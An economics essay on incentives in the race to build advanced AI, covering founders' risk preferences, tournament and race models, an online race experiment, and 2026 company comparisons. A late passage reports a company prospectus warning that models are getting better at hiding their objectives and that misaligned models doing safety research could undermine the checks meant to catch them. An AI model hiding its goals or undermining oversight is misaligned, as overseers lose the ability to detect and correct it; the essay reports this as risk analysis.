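Economists call it risk-shifting when someone chooses a riskier course because others bear part of the loss. The idea goes back to Jensen and Meckling (1976), who tried to explain why companies don't finance themselves almost entirely with loans. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in only $10,000 of her own, because she would favour long shots.

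She could spend the $100 million loan on one of two projects. One returns $101 million for certain. The other has a 10 percent chance of returning $500 million and otherwise returns nothing. Ignoring interest, the safe project leaves her with $1 million after she repays the loan. The risky project leaves her with $40 million on average, even though the project loses money on average and the lender loses an average of $90 million. Jensen and Meckling compared someone in her position to a poker player who is using borrowed money and can lose only a small stake of their own.

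They also noted that lenders who realise she could switch to the long shot will pay less for her bonds, which restrains her because she bears that cost. The people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have no contract with the developer, so they can't charge it more for taking a bigger risk or withdraw what they have at stake.

### A person can die only once

An AI developer risks more than the entrepreneur's $10,000 because she could lose her life. But that loss is also limited, since her own death is equally bad for her whether she dies alone or with eight billion others. A chemist who tests an explosive alone in a desert and a developer who releases a dangerous AI system might each face a 1 percent chance of dying. If both cared only about themselves, they would take the same precautions, even though the developer could also kill everyone else.

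The companies in Shavell's analysis had a similar ceiling on their losses because they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses an opposing effect, in which precautions are cheaper than they look because the money spent on them might otherwise have gone to victims. Similarly, if a developer who thinks she has a 25 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe spends $1 billion on safety, she gives up money she thinks she had only a 75 percent chance of living to enjoy. But this discount is small unless the danger is already very great.

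Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that a 10 percent chance of human extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population look identical to an individual, who has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Yet many people feel extinction is much worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest an evolutionary reason. A person who dies may leave children, but extinction leaves nobody, so people may be willing to take greater risks with their own lives than humanity should take with its survival.

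Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives to decide whether to release transformative AI. They think these people's careers and public appearances suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk", though they haven't measured this. But someone can accept some risk of death without being unusually reckless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that we shouldn't rule out an action merely because it means knowingly risking one's life, especially if the risk seems small and the potential gain is great.

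A penalty imposed before any disaster would give developers more to lose. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they release a system without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm follows. He accepts that no company could deposit enough to match the cost of global ruin, but finds that even a smaller deposit would make a developer wait for a bigger prize before releasing a system.

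### Money matters less to people who have a lot of it

The prize may be worth less to a rich founder than its size suggests. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. A founder who goes from $100,000 to $1 billion multiplies her wealth by 10,000 and gains 9.2 units, the natural logarithm of 10,000. If she then goes from $1 billion to $24 billion, roughly what each Anthropic founder now has, she gains only 3.2 units, although she adds about 23 times as many dollars. She should therefore be less willing to risk her life for more money once she is rich.

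Jones's 2023 model can be used to estimate how much more a founder would value survival than the prize. It assumes that a year of life is worth six times the average American's annual consumption of about $40,000. Suppose a founder with $1 billion spends $40 million a year, or 1,000 times the average. With logarithmic utility, a year of her life scores 6 + ln(1,000), or 12.9. If winning let her spend 24 times as much, that score would rise by 3.2, so her survival is worth about four times the prize. She would still take a shortcut that added ten percentage points to her chance of winning and one point to the chance of catastrophe. For the same gain, she would accept up to about 2.5 points of added risk.

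The answer changes if the value of extra money falls faster as a person gets richer. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of one, while Hall and Woodward's cautious founder, who valued a startup at almost nothing, had a coefficient of two. The table shows the largest added chance of catastrophe that different people would accept to raise their chance of spending 24 times as much by ten percentage points.

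| Risk-aversion coefficient | Average American | Founder who spends $40 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 5.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.001 points |

A very rich founder with a risk-aversion coefficient of two would refuse any shortcut that added more than a 1-in-73,000 chance of catastrophe. An equally rich founder with logarithmic utility would accept about 1,800 times as much risk. For someone with ordinary wealth, the same difference in risk aversion changes the acceptable risk only about threefold. A company that selects a risk-tolerant leader may therefore give up much more protection against catastrophe if that leader is already rich.

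Jones found the same sensitivity when he asked how much danger a whole society should accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. If each year of such growth carried a 1 percent chance of extinction, a society with logarithmic utility should continue for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for living standards 55 times as high. With a risk-aversion coefficient of two, it should stop once the total risk reached about 4 percent. If the risk were 2 percent a year, even the logarithmic society should stop immediately. In his 2025 slides, Jones wonders, next to the one-in-three result, whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". He offers no evidence for this, and the experiments on entrepreneurs used stakes far too small to settle it.

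All these figures depend on the assumption that the prize is spending money. A founder who wants to decide how AI changes the world might value a second unit of influence as much as the first, in which case wealth would not make her cautious in the same way.

### When the prize is a longer life

A longer life is a different kind of prize, because its value doesn't fall as consumption rises. Jones assumed that successful AI might cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. With a risk-aversion coefficient of two, this raised the extinction risk worth accepting from about 5 percent to 29 percent. A person who expects to die of cancer cares about her total risk of death and may not mind much whether it comes from cancer or from AI.

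In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and under many assumptions he finds that they should accept even a high probability of catastrophe and move quickly. In the simplest version of the arithmetic, someone who has 40 years left, but would have 200 years left with superintelligence, gains expected years of life at any risk of catastrophe below 80 percent.

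For people who reason this way, wanting to survive becomes a reason to build AGI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Selfish people don't count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

The comparison with surgery supports building superintelligence eventually more than it supports taking shortcuts. A patient with a 1 percent chance of dying in the next year should still wait that year if surgeons could use it to cut the risk of the operation by five points. Altman and Amodei are in their forties and face a yearly risk of death well below 1 percent, so on this reasoning they should be more patient than most. Bostrom's models allow for progress in safety, and the case for haste depends on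 how much another year would reduce the risk.

### Leaders who care about other people

AI leaders have families, and most people don't want strangers to die. Even slight concern for others greatly changes the calculation. If a developer gave each stranger's life one-millionth of the weight she gave her own, eight billion deaths would be as bad to her as dying 8,000 times. At the ten-to-one odds in the first example, she would decline the gamble unless she valued the prize more than 800 of her own lives.

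Few people's concern grows in proportion to the number of victims, so this probably exaggerates the effect. Caring about others can also be a reason to hurry. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant notes that wanting one's children to live happily is a reason to delay longer, while wanting the same for ageing parents is a reason to delay less. A founder who expects AI to cure diseases will count the patients it would save as well as the people it might kill. Concern for others therefore brings her calculation closer to society's, but only if she judges the benefits and dangers correctly.

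### A catastrophe would destroy the prize too

Even a founder who cared only about money would have a reason to avoid an AI catastrophe, because nobody can enjoy a fortune after one. In the model, a founder loses both her life and any prize she might have won if a catastrophe happens.

If the shortcut raises her chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent, the extra one-percentage-point chance of catastrophe lowers her expected payoff by 0.01 × (the value of her survival + 0.4 × the prize). She declines if she values her survival at more than 9.6 times the prize, instead of ten times, so the objection hardly changes the result for a small risk. It matters more for a large risk. Even if she placed no value on her life apart from the prize, she would refuse a shortcut that added more than 25 percentage points of risk.

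*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that accounts for this objection, because disaster leaves every company with nothing. In that model, a developer's choice depends on her "enmity", or how bad she thinks a rival's victory would be, on a scale from 0 (as good as winning herself) to 1 (as bad as disaster). With the same 30 percent starting chance, she takes the one-point shortcut if her enmity is above about 0.09, meaning she thinks a rival's victory is more than about 9 percent as bad as disaster.

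A windfall clause commits the winner to giving part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. If the companies valued those causes as highly as their own profits, promising to give away half would halve their enmity. A developer with an enmity of 0.15 would then decline the shortcut.

### Believing that one's own victory is safer

In the inequality, *b* includes only the danger that the developer adds. If a rival would release an equally dangerous system next month, she adds almost no danger by releasing hers now, so *b* is close to zero.

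Tan shows that fear of death can have no effect on a racer's decision. In his model, two rivals race to release artificial general intelligence, and a failure kills both, whoever released the system. Suppose the system costs 10 units to build and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and each racer would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe. A developer with no rival would wait until the prize was worth about 122 units. Someone who counted both racers' losses would wait until it was worth about 233, and someone who also counted the rest of humanity's would wait much longer. But a racer who expects the other to go ahead will release the system once the prize passes about 11 units, even if she would lose a million units in a catastrophe. This result depends on her believing that the rival will certainly release a system that is no safer. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, fear of death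 affects her decision again.

If she thinks the rival's system would be more dangerous than hers, *b* can be negative. Say she expects a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if her company wins and 20 percent if a rival does. With a 30 percent chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20, or 15.5 percent. A shortcut raises her chance of winning to 40 percent but also raises the risk from her own system to 7 percent. The overall risk becomes 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 20, or 14.8 percent. Because she believes the shortcut makes catastrophe less likely, she would take it even if the prize were worth nothing to her.

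Whether the shortcut seems safer to her depends on how risky she thinks her rival is. If the rival's real risk is 10 percent, the same shortcut raises the overall risk from 8.5 to 8.8 percent. It lowers the overall risk only if the rival's risk is above 13 percent, and she can't reliably tell whether it is. Tan calls her extra incentive to race the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by how much safer she thinks she is than her rival, so the worse she thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eagerly she races.

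Greed could still influence the result by changing what a founder believes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws on psychological research to argue that AI developers, like other people, tend to see themselves as doing good and to form beliefs that suit their interests. A founder with billions of dollars at stake could change the result just by judging her rival's risk to be 14 percent rather than 12, without ever deciding to risk everyone's life for money.

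### Taking risks with people who have not agreed

Some critics think a developer is wrong to make this calculation on everyone's behalf. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a lifting bridge and asks the family in the back whether he should jump it. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström objects that Altman, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

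Häggström accepts some risk to others, since even crossing a street endangers them slightly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter." He puts his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name a limit but thinks the current risk, which he puts in double digits, is far too high. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, since 35 releases at 2 percent each would more likely than not end in extinction.

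Consent is hard to define when a project affects everyone. Häggström accepts that nobody could carry out a large project if every person had a veto, and that a majority vote would expose the people who voted against a project to its risks. He concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the public, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doubts that the companies would stop just because the public told them to, so he also wants strict regulation, first in the United States and soon afterwards in binding international agreements.

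Someone who accepts Bostrom's comparison with surgery could reply that delaying AI also imposes a risk without consent, on people who will die before a cure arrives. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that kind of case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom and Häggström disagree about what the public should choose, but the reply doesn't justify letting a company's founders choose for the public.

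### The values at which survival deters

The enmity scale measures any prize against extinction, which makes it possible to compare founders who want different things. The table shows the largest added risk of catastrophe a founder would accept to raise her chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent.

| How bad a rival's victory seems, compared with extinction | Largest added risk she accepts |
|---|---|
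| 1 percent as bad | 0.1 points |
| 10 percent as bad | 1.1 points |
| 50 percent as bad | 7.1 points |
| Equally bad | 25 points |

The founder with $1 billion and logarithmic utility, who wants only to spend more, would accept about a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. With a risk-aversion coefficient of two, she would accept only about 0.01 percent, and her wish to live would rule out almost any shortcut she recognised as dangerous. A founder who fears that a rival would become a dictator would accept a much higher risk. OpenAI's founders expressed that fear about Demis Hassabis in 2017, and then about Musk. If they meant it literally, they had a stronger reason to gamble than money alone would give someone already rich.

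Nobody has measured where any AI leader falls on this scale. Even a founder at the top of it, who thought losing was as bad as extinction, would refuse a shortcut that she expected to raise the risk of catastrophe by more than 25 percentage points. But if she thought the shortcut made a catastrophe less likely, her wish to live would be a reason to take it.

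## Do competitors who fall behind take more risk?

A founder whose company is far ahead in the race can gain very little from a risky shortcut, but the same shortcut may be a trailing competitor's only chance of winning.

### Why uncertainty helps whoever is behind

Suppose a company trails its rival by 10 points, and the gap will change by a random amount before the finish. That change is normally distributed with a mean of zero. Its standard deviation is 5 points if the company chooses a steady plan and 20 if it chooses an erratic one. Neither plan improves the company's position on average, but its chance of overtaking its rival is 2 percent with the steady plan and 31 percent with the erratic one. The company's choice of the erratic plan therefore lowers the leader's chance of winning from 98 to 69 percent.

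The table shows how the benefit of the erratic plan depends on the size of the gap.

| Points behind | Chance of winning, steady plan | Chance of winning, erratic plan | Gain from the erratic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 48% | 6 points |
| 5 | 16% | 40% | 24 points |
| 10 | 2% | 31% | 29 points |
| 20 | Less than 0.1% | 16% | 16 points |
| 40 | Almost nil | 2% | 2 points |

A company is most tempted to gamble when it is moderately behind. One that is nearly level has little reason to gamble, and one that is far behind will almost certainly lose whatever it does.

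A trailing company would even accept a lower average score for more uncertainty. If the erratic plan lowered its average score by 10 points, a company 10 points behind would still win 16 percent of the time, about seven times as often as with the steady plan. The erratic plan is better only because the winner takes everything. If each point were worth the same amount of money, the company would have no reason to prefer the erratic plan and would reject it if it lowered the average score.

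Economists call a contest that pays people by rank a tournament. Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) explained why employers might use one. A large gap between the prizes makes people work harder, and the employer needs to know only who did best. In their model, contestants choose how hard to work, and luck also affects the result. Hvide's *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002) let contestants choose their risk as well, and found that an ordinary tournament then encourages a lot of risk and little effort, because working harder barely changes anyone's chances when luck mostly decides the result.

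### Choosing a different path

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, applied this reasoning to companies in a research race that never ends. He found conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the trailing firm a risky one. He describes this as a formal version of the idea in sport that the side behind has nothing to lose. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe*, found the same pattern among patient players once one was far enough ahead. But the paper also gives a condition under which both players gamble when neither is far ahead, so the leader may then take as much risk as its pursuer.

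A trailing firm can also gain by doing something different from the leader. Suppose the leader's design has a 60 percent chance of working. If the trailing firm copies it, both will succeed or fail together, and the trailing firm will stay behind. If it instead tries an unrelated design with only a 30 percent chance of working, it has a 12 percent chance of overtaking the leader, because its own design must work and the leader's must fail. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, found that trailing firms accept a less promising path for this reason, and that leaders therefore pull further ahead on average.

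In these models, risk means uncertain progress, not harm to people. The theory therefore applies to catastrophe only when competitors can catch up by skipping precautions.

### Fund managers and weightlifters

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) looked for this behaviour in mutual funds in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*. Investors move money towards funds that did well in the past year, and managers usually earn more when they manage more money, so each year works like a tournament. Among 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991, those losing at mid-year tended to increase the volatility of their returns afterwards by more than those winning. The difference grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

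*Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) found no tendency for trailing funds to take more risk when it used daily returns instead of monthly ones. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, too few to measure a fund's risk well. Busse also showed that correlation between one day's return and the next had biased the monthly estimates. So the best-known example of trailing competitors taking more risk may largely be a measurement error.

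Weightlifting gives cleaner evidence because lifters announce the weight they will attempt. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) could therefore separate the risk each lifter chose from how well the lifter then performed. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less. The gains in the table of steady and erratic plans follow a similar pattern. Lifters near the top also succeeded less often than their ability would suggest, even though they had the most to gain.

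If AI companies behave like weightlifters, the main concern is companies close enough to win, and a company with no realistic chance may be relatively harmless. But a lifter who fails an attempt loses a medal at worst and the other competitors benefit, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm competitors too.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which taking risks endangers everyone. The enmity scale, which measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with disaster, comes from this model. Each team has a capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no danger). Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works. If the AI fails,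 every team gets nothing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one is ahead by 0.3, and each considers losing as bad as disaster. If the leader took every precaution, its rival could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. It would do so because a nearly 70 percent chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader would then have to lower its safety too, and the rival could undercut it again. This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.3, because the rival could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee disaster. The more capable team wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

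If the leader had been 0.9 ahead, the risk would have been only 10 percent. If losing were half as bad as disaster, a leader who was 0.3 ahead could stop at a safety level of 0.6. In this model, a trailing company can make a race more dangerous without releasing anything. The leader builds the dangerous system, but it skimps on safety because its rival is close behind and willing to skimp more.

Armstrong and his colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when the advantage of the most capable team possible over the least capable is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

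| What each team knows | Two teams, losing as bad as disaster | Five teams, losing as bad as disaster | Two teams, losing half as bad | Five teams, losing half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones choose less safety. For example, if two teams consider losing as bad as disaster, one with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, while one with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.25. AI companies publish their benchmark scores, so they are probably closest to the bottom row.

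Letting teams see everyone's capability can make the race more dangerous than letting them see only their own, but it can be slightly safer when capability matters little and enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

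Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a model in which companies choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each company races harder when there are more companies, provided that the industry's total danger at a given research effort stays the same. In his main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit chosen to serve all three would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's forecast and adjusted the strength of competition to match that speed.

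Gan also considered what would happen if every company immediately published its discoveries about making AI more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, and the companies would slow down to the pace they would have agreed on. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing that a rival is close makes a team less careful. Teams in that model can know each other's positions but can't use each other's discoveries, so one can still get ahead. Gan notes that publication would work less well in practice, because companies would publish late and withhold some research, and what they published would help foreign competitors.

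### When the loser dies too

A losing fund manager or weightlifter can gamble freely because a failed gamble leaves them about where they would have been anyway, but a trailing AI developer still has her life to lose. In the earlier comparison of prizes with survival, a founder with $1 billion and logarithmic utility valued her life at about four times the prize. If her company were trailing, she would accept up to about seven percentage points of added catastrophe risk for the erratic plan, which raises a trailing company's chance of winning by 29 points. A leader with the same values would accept no added risk for that plan because it would lower her chance of winning.

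In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race can be more dangerous when a disaster ruins the loser as well as the winner. Suppose one team is ahead by 0.1 and losing is half as bad as disaster. If a failure ruined only the team that caused it, the trailing team could drop out and keep half the value of winning, whatever happened to the leader. It would try to overtake only if the leader's chance of failure were below 40 percent, so the leader could win by accepting a 40 percent chance. If a failure ruins both teams, the trailing team keeps that half only if the leader avoids disaster. Dropping out is therefore worth less, and the trailing team keeps trying to overtake until the leader's chance of failure reaches 80 percent.

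The effect disappears if losing is already as bad as disaster, because the trailing team then has nothing to protect by dropping out. It also disappears if the leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution. Between these extremes, the fact that a disaster would harm everyone makes the trailing team less cautious, because dropping out wouldn't keep it safe. Tan's racer was in a similar position when she released her system because she expected her rival to release one anyway.

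States that fall behind may also take more risk. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that weaker countries losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. A nuclear war would kill people in those countries too, but a country that feared it could no longer retaliate might accept a greater risk of accidental war.

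### Races in which people copy whoever is winning

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team calculates its best response to the others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which people copy strategies that have worked for others. In its main example, developers who ignore safety move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains.

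When the race is short, almost all the reward comes from finishing first. Two careful developers share the prize equally. Two careless developers also share it but finish sooner, so if they avoid disaster, each earns 0.75 of a prize in the time the careful pair take to earn half a prize each. Careless pairs therefore earn more on average when the chance of disaster is below 33 percent. A careless developer who competes with a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness can spread even when everyone would be better off without it. Han and his colleagues calculate that this happens when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, careful developers do better and others copy them.

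With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises from 78 to 94 percent, because one careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones. In a long race, where most of the money comes from products sold along the way, carefulness spreads much more easily. It can even spread so far that the developers would earn more by taking more risks.

These judgments about what is better are based only on what the developers earn. A 30 percent chance of disaster might suit two companies that could lose only their profits, but the public would be unlikely to accept it if the disaster could kill people.

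Han and colleagues mostly modeled disasters that hurt only the careless developer, but they also tested versions in which a careful developer loses some or all of its earnings when a careless rival fails. This made little difference in short races but made carelessness slightly more common in long ones, because being careful no longer protected a developer from its rival's mistakes.

### A race with real people

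Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a small version of such a race online, each as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

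Players earned a little in each round, and unsafe development always paid more than safe development, whatever the other player did. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it equally. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

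The bonus made a tiny lead very valuable. If both players chose safe development for nine rounds, they would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose unsafe development once, that player would win by half a step. Even with a cap of 90 percent, that player's chance of a setback would be only 10 percent, and their expected earnings would be about 99 units.

Before the race, each participant also chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The researchers preregistered two main predictions, that people would develop more safely when the cap was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's choice of gamble would predict how often they chose unsafe development.

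Neither prediction held. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. Players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time with either cap. Those who had chosen riskier gambles were slightly less likely to develop unsafely, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers added the 10 percent cap later, after players didn't behave as the original model predicted. Players with that cap chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, so people did respond to a very low risk. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after controlling for players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in nationality, as 69 percent of players with the 10 percent cap were South African, compared with 23 percent of those with the 60 percent cap.

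The failure of the second prediction matters most for the worry about who leads AI companies. If people's taste for risk hardly affects how they race, replacing a bold leader with a cautious one may change little. The estimates are precise enough to make a large link with the gambles unlikely. At most, a player who picked the riskiest gamble would have about a 55 percent chance of choosing unsafe development, compared with 50 percent for one who picked the safest. But one choice between six small gambles is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk, and how the Dutch entrepreneurs described themselves was only weakly related to their choices in a paid gamble. The sample also probably included few people as extreme as the founders in question.

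### Rivals mattered more clearly than position

Players responded most clearly to what their rival had just done. In the simplest analysis that included the previous round, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had made one in that round, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. Players may have been retaliating, trying to keep up or imitating. The link was weaker in the model the researchers had registered in advance, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

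Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker still. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, though this could be chance. This may be partly because unsafe choices help players get ahead, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to make them. Fernández Domingos and Han then let the effect of position depend on what both players had done in the previous round. The table shows what their fullest analysis implies for a player one step further ahead.

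| Choices in the previous round | Odds of an unsafe choice are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both players chose safe | 0.74 |
| Only the rival chose unsafe | 0.92 |
| Only the player chose unsafe | 1.19 |
| Both players chose unsafe | 1.23 |

After two safe choices, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafely when level would have about a 57 percent chance when one step behind. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and being further ahead was associated with more unsafe development. The researchers hadn't planned to test either pattern, so both could be due to chance, and they warn against treating the associations as causal.

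The experiment also couldn't show that competition itself made people act less safely, because everyone had a rival and the prize was always the same. Testing that would require a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller bonus. Fernández Domingos and Han note that in other experiments, people took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took a larger share of the reward, though the results vary with the rules of the contest.

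The rules gave trailing players an unusually strong reason to develop unsafely. Only a winner or someone who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose risked no setback and earned more in every round by choosing unsafe development. Even so, the effect of being behind was small and unstable.

An AI catastrophe would harm the losing company too. If a setback in the experiment had wiped out both players' earnings, some players might have been more careful because they were risking the other player's money too. Others might have taken more risk, as in the race models, because playing safe would no longer have protected them from a careless rival. The experiment doesn't show which reaction would be stronger. The stakes were also small, since no player could earn more than £5 in bonuses.

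## Are trailing AI companies less cautious than the leaders?

In tournament models, trailing competitors gamble because losing pays nothing. So far, falling behind has cost real AI companies much less than that.

### Does the winner take everything?

At the start of June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but added that the lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic lost ground over the summer, partly because users disliked several of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In October, Google and Meta both released models with excellent benchmark scores in the same week. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many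 benchmarks, and was three points behind on a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis (Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*). Open models, which anyone can download and run, have usually trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years.

Companies that fall behind also keep their customers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the third quarter, when its models compared badly with OpenAI's, it took in $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Unlike the runner-up in a winner-take-all contest, Anthropic still grew faster than almost any company its size.

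A trailing company can even earn money from the leader. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI. The deal was originally worth $45 billion and had grown to as much as $120.5 billion by October, with Anthropic due to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. SpaceX will still have a very large customer even if xAI's models never catch up.

All this gives a company in second or third place something to lose, which makes a desperate gamble less attractive than it is in the models. Unless the market changes, AI looks more like an industry with several large sellers than a race with one winner.

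### A lead that could become permanent

If AI systems took over the work of improving AI (recursive self-improvement), a small lead could become very large.

Suppose two companies each need six months to build every new generation of models, and one is three months behind the other. The leader finishes its fifth generation after 30 months, when its rival has finished four. Now suppose each generation halves the time needed to build the next, so that they take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. The leader finishes its fifth generation after about 11.6 months, when its rival has finished only one. The rival is still three months behind, but it now trails by four generations instead of one.

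Nobody knows whether the speed-up would continue for that long. Chip shortages or slow experiments could stop it, and the rival could copy or steal what the leader had learned. But if a company's executives believe such a moment is near, they have a reason to act as if the winner will take everything, even if the company has healthy revenue.

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, suggests that its leaders take the possibility of losing to rivals seriously. Mowshowitz, who has long warned about AI catastrophe, paraphrases it as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose if it doesn't manage this. But companies try to list every risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to lose.

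The same document describes how the plan could go wrong. Self-improving models could pass their flaws to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). According to a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". Misaligned models could therefore undermine the work meant to catch them. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so the company expects its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

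Anthropic later amended the prospectus to say that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company said none of its current models had crossed the threshold, but admitted it had not always noticed promptly when its development sped up. It didn't expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and was considering new rules to preserve that oversight.

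If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic has told investors that it needs to automate AI research to keep up, but can't yet do so safely without people in charge. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards greater autonomy while admitting that safety might not keep up. Anthropic was one of the leading companies when it wrote this, so companies in the lead can also fear losing.

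### How the companies compare

The most systematic comparison of AI companies' precautions is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The table shows each company's overall result and its grades for safety frameworks (its published rules for handling dangerous models) and risk assessment (which includes testing by outsiders).

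| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
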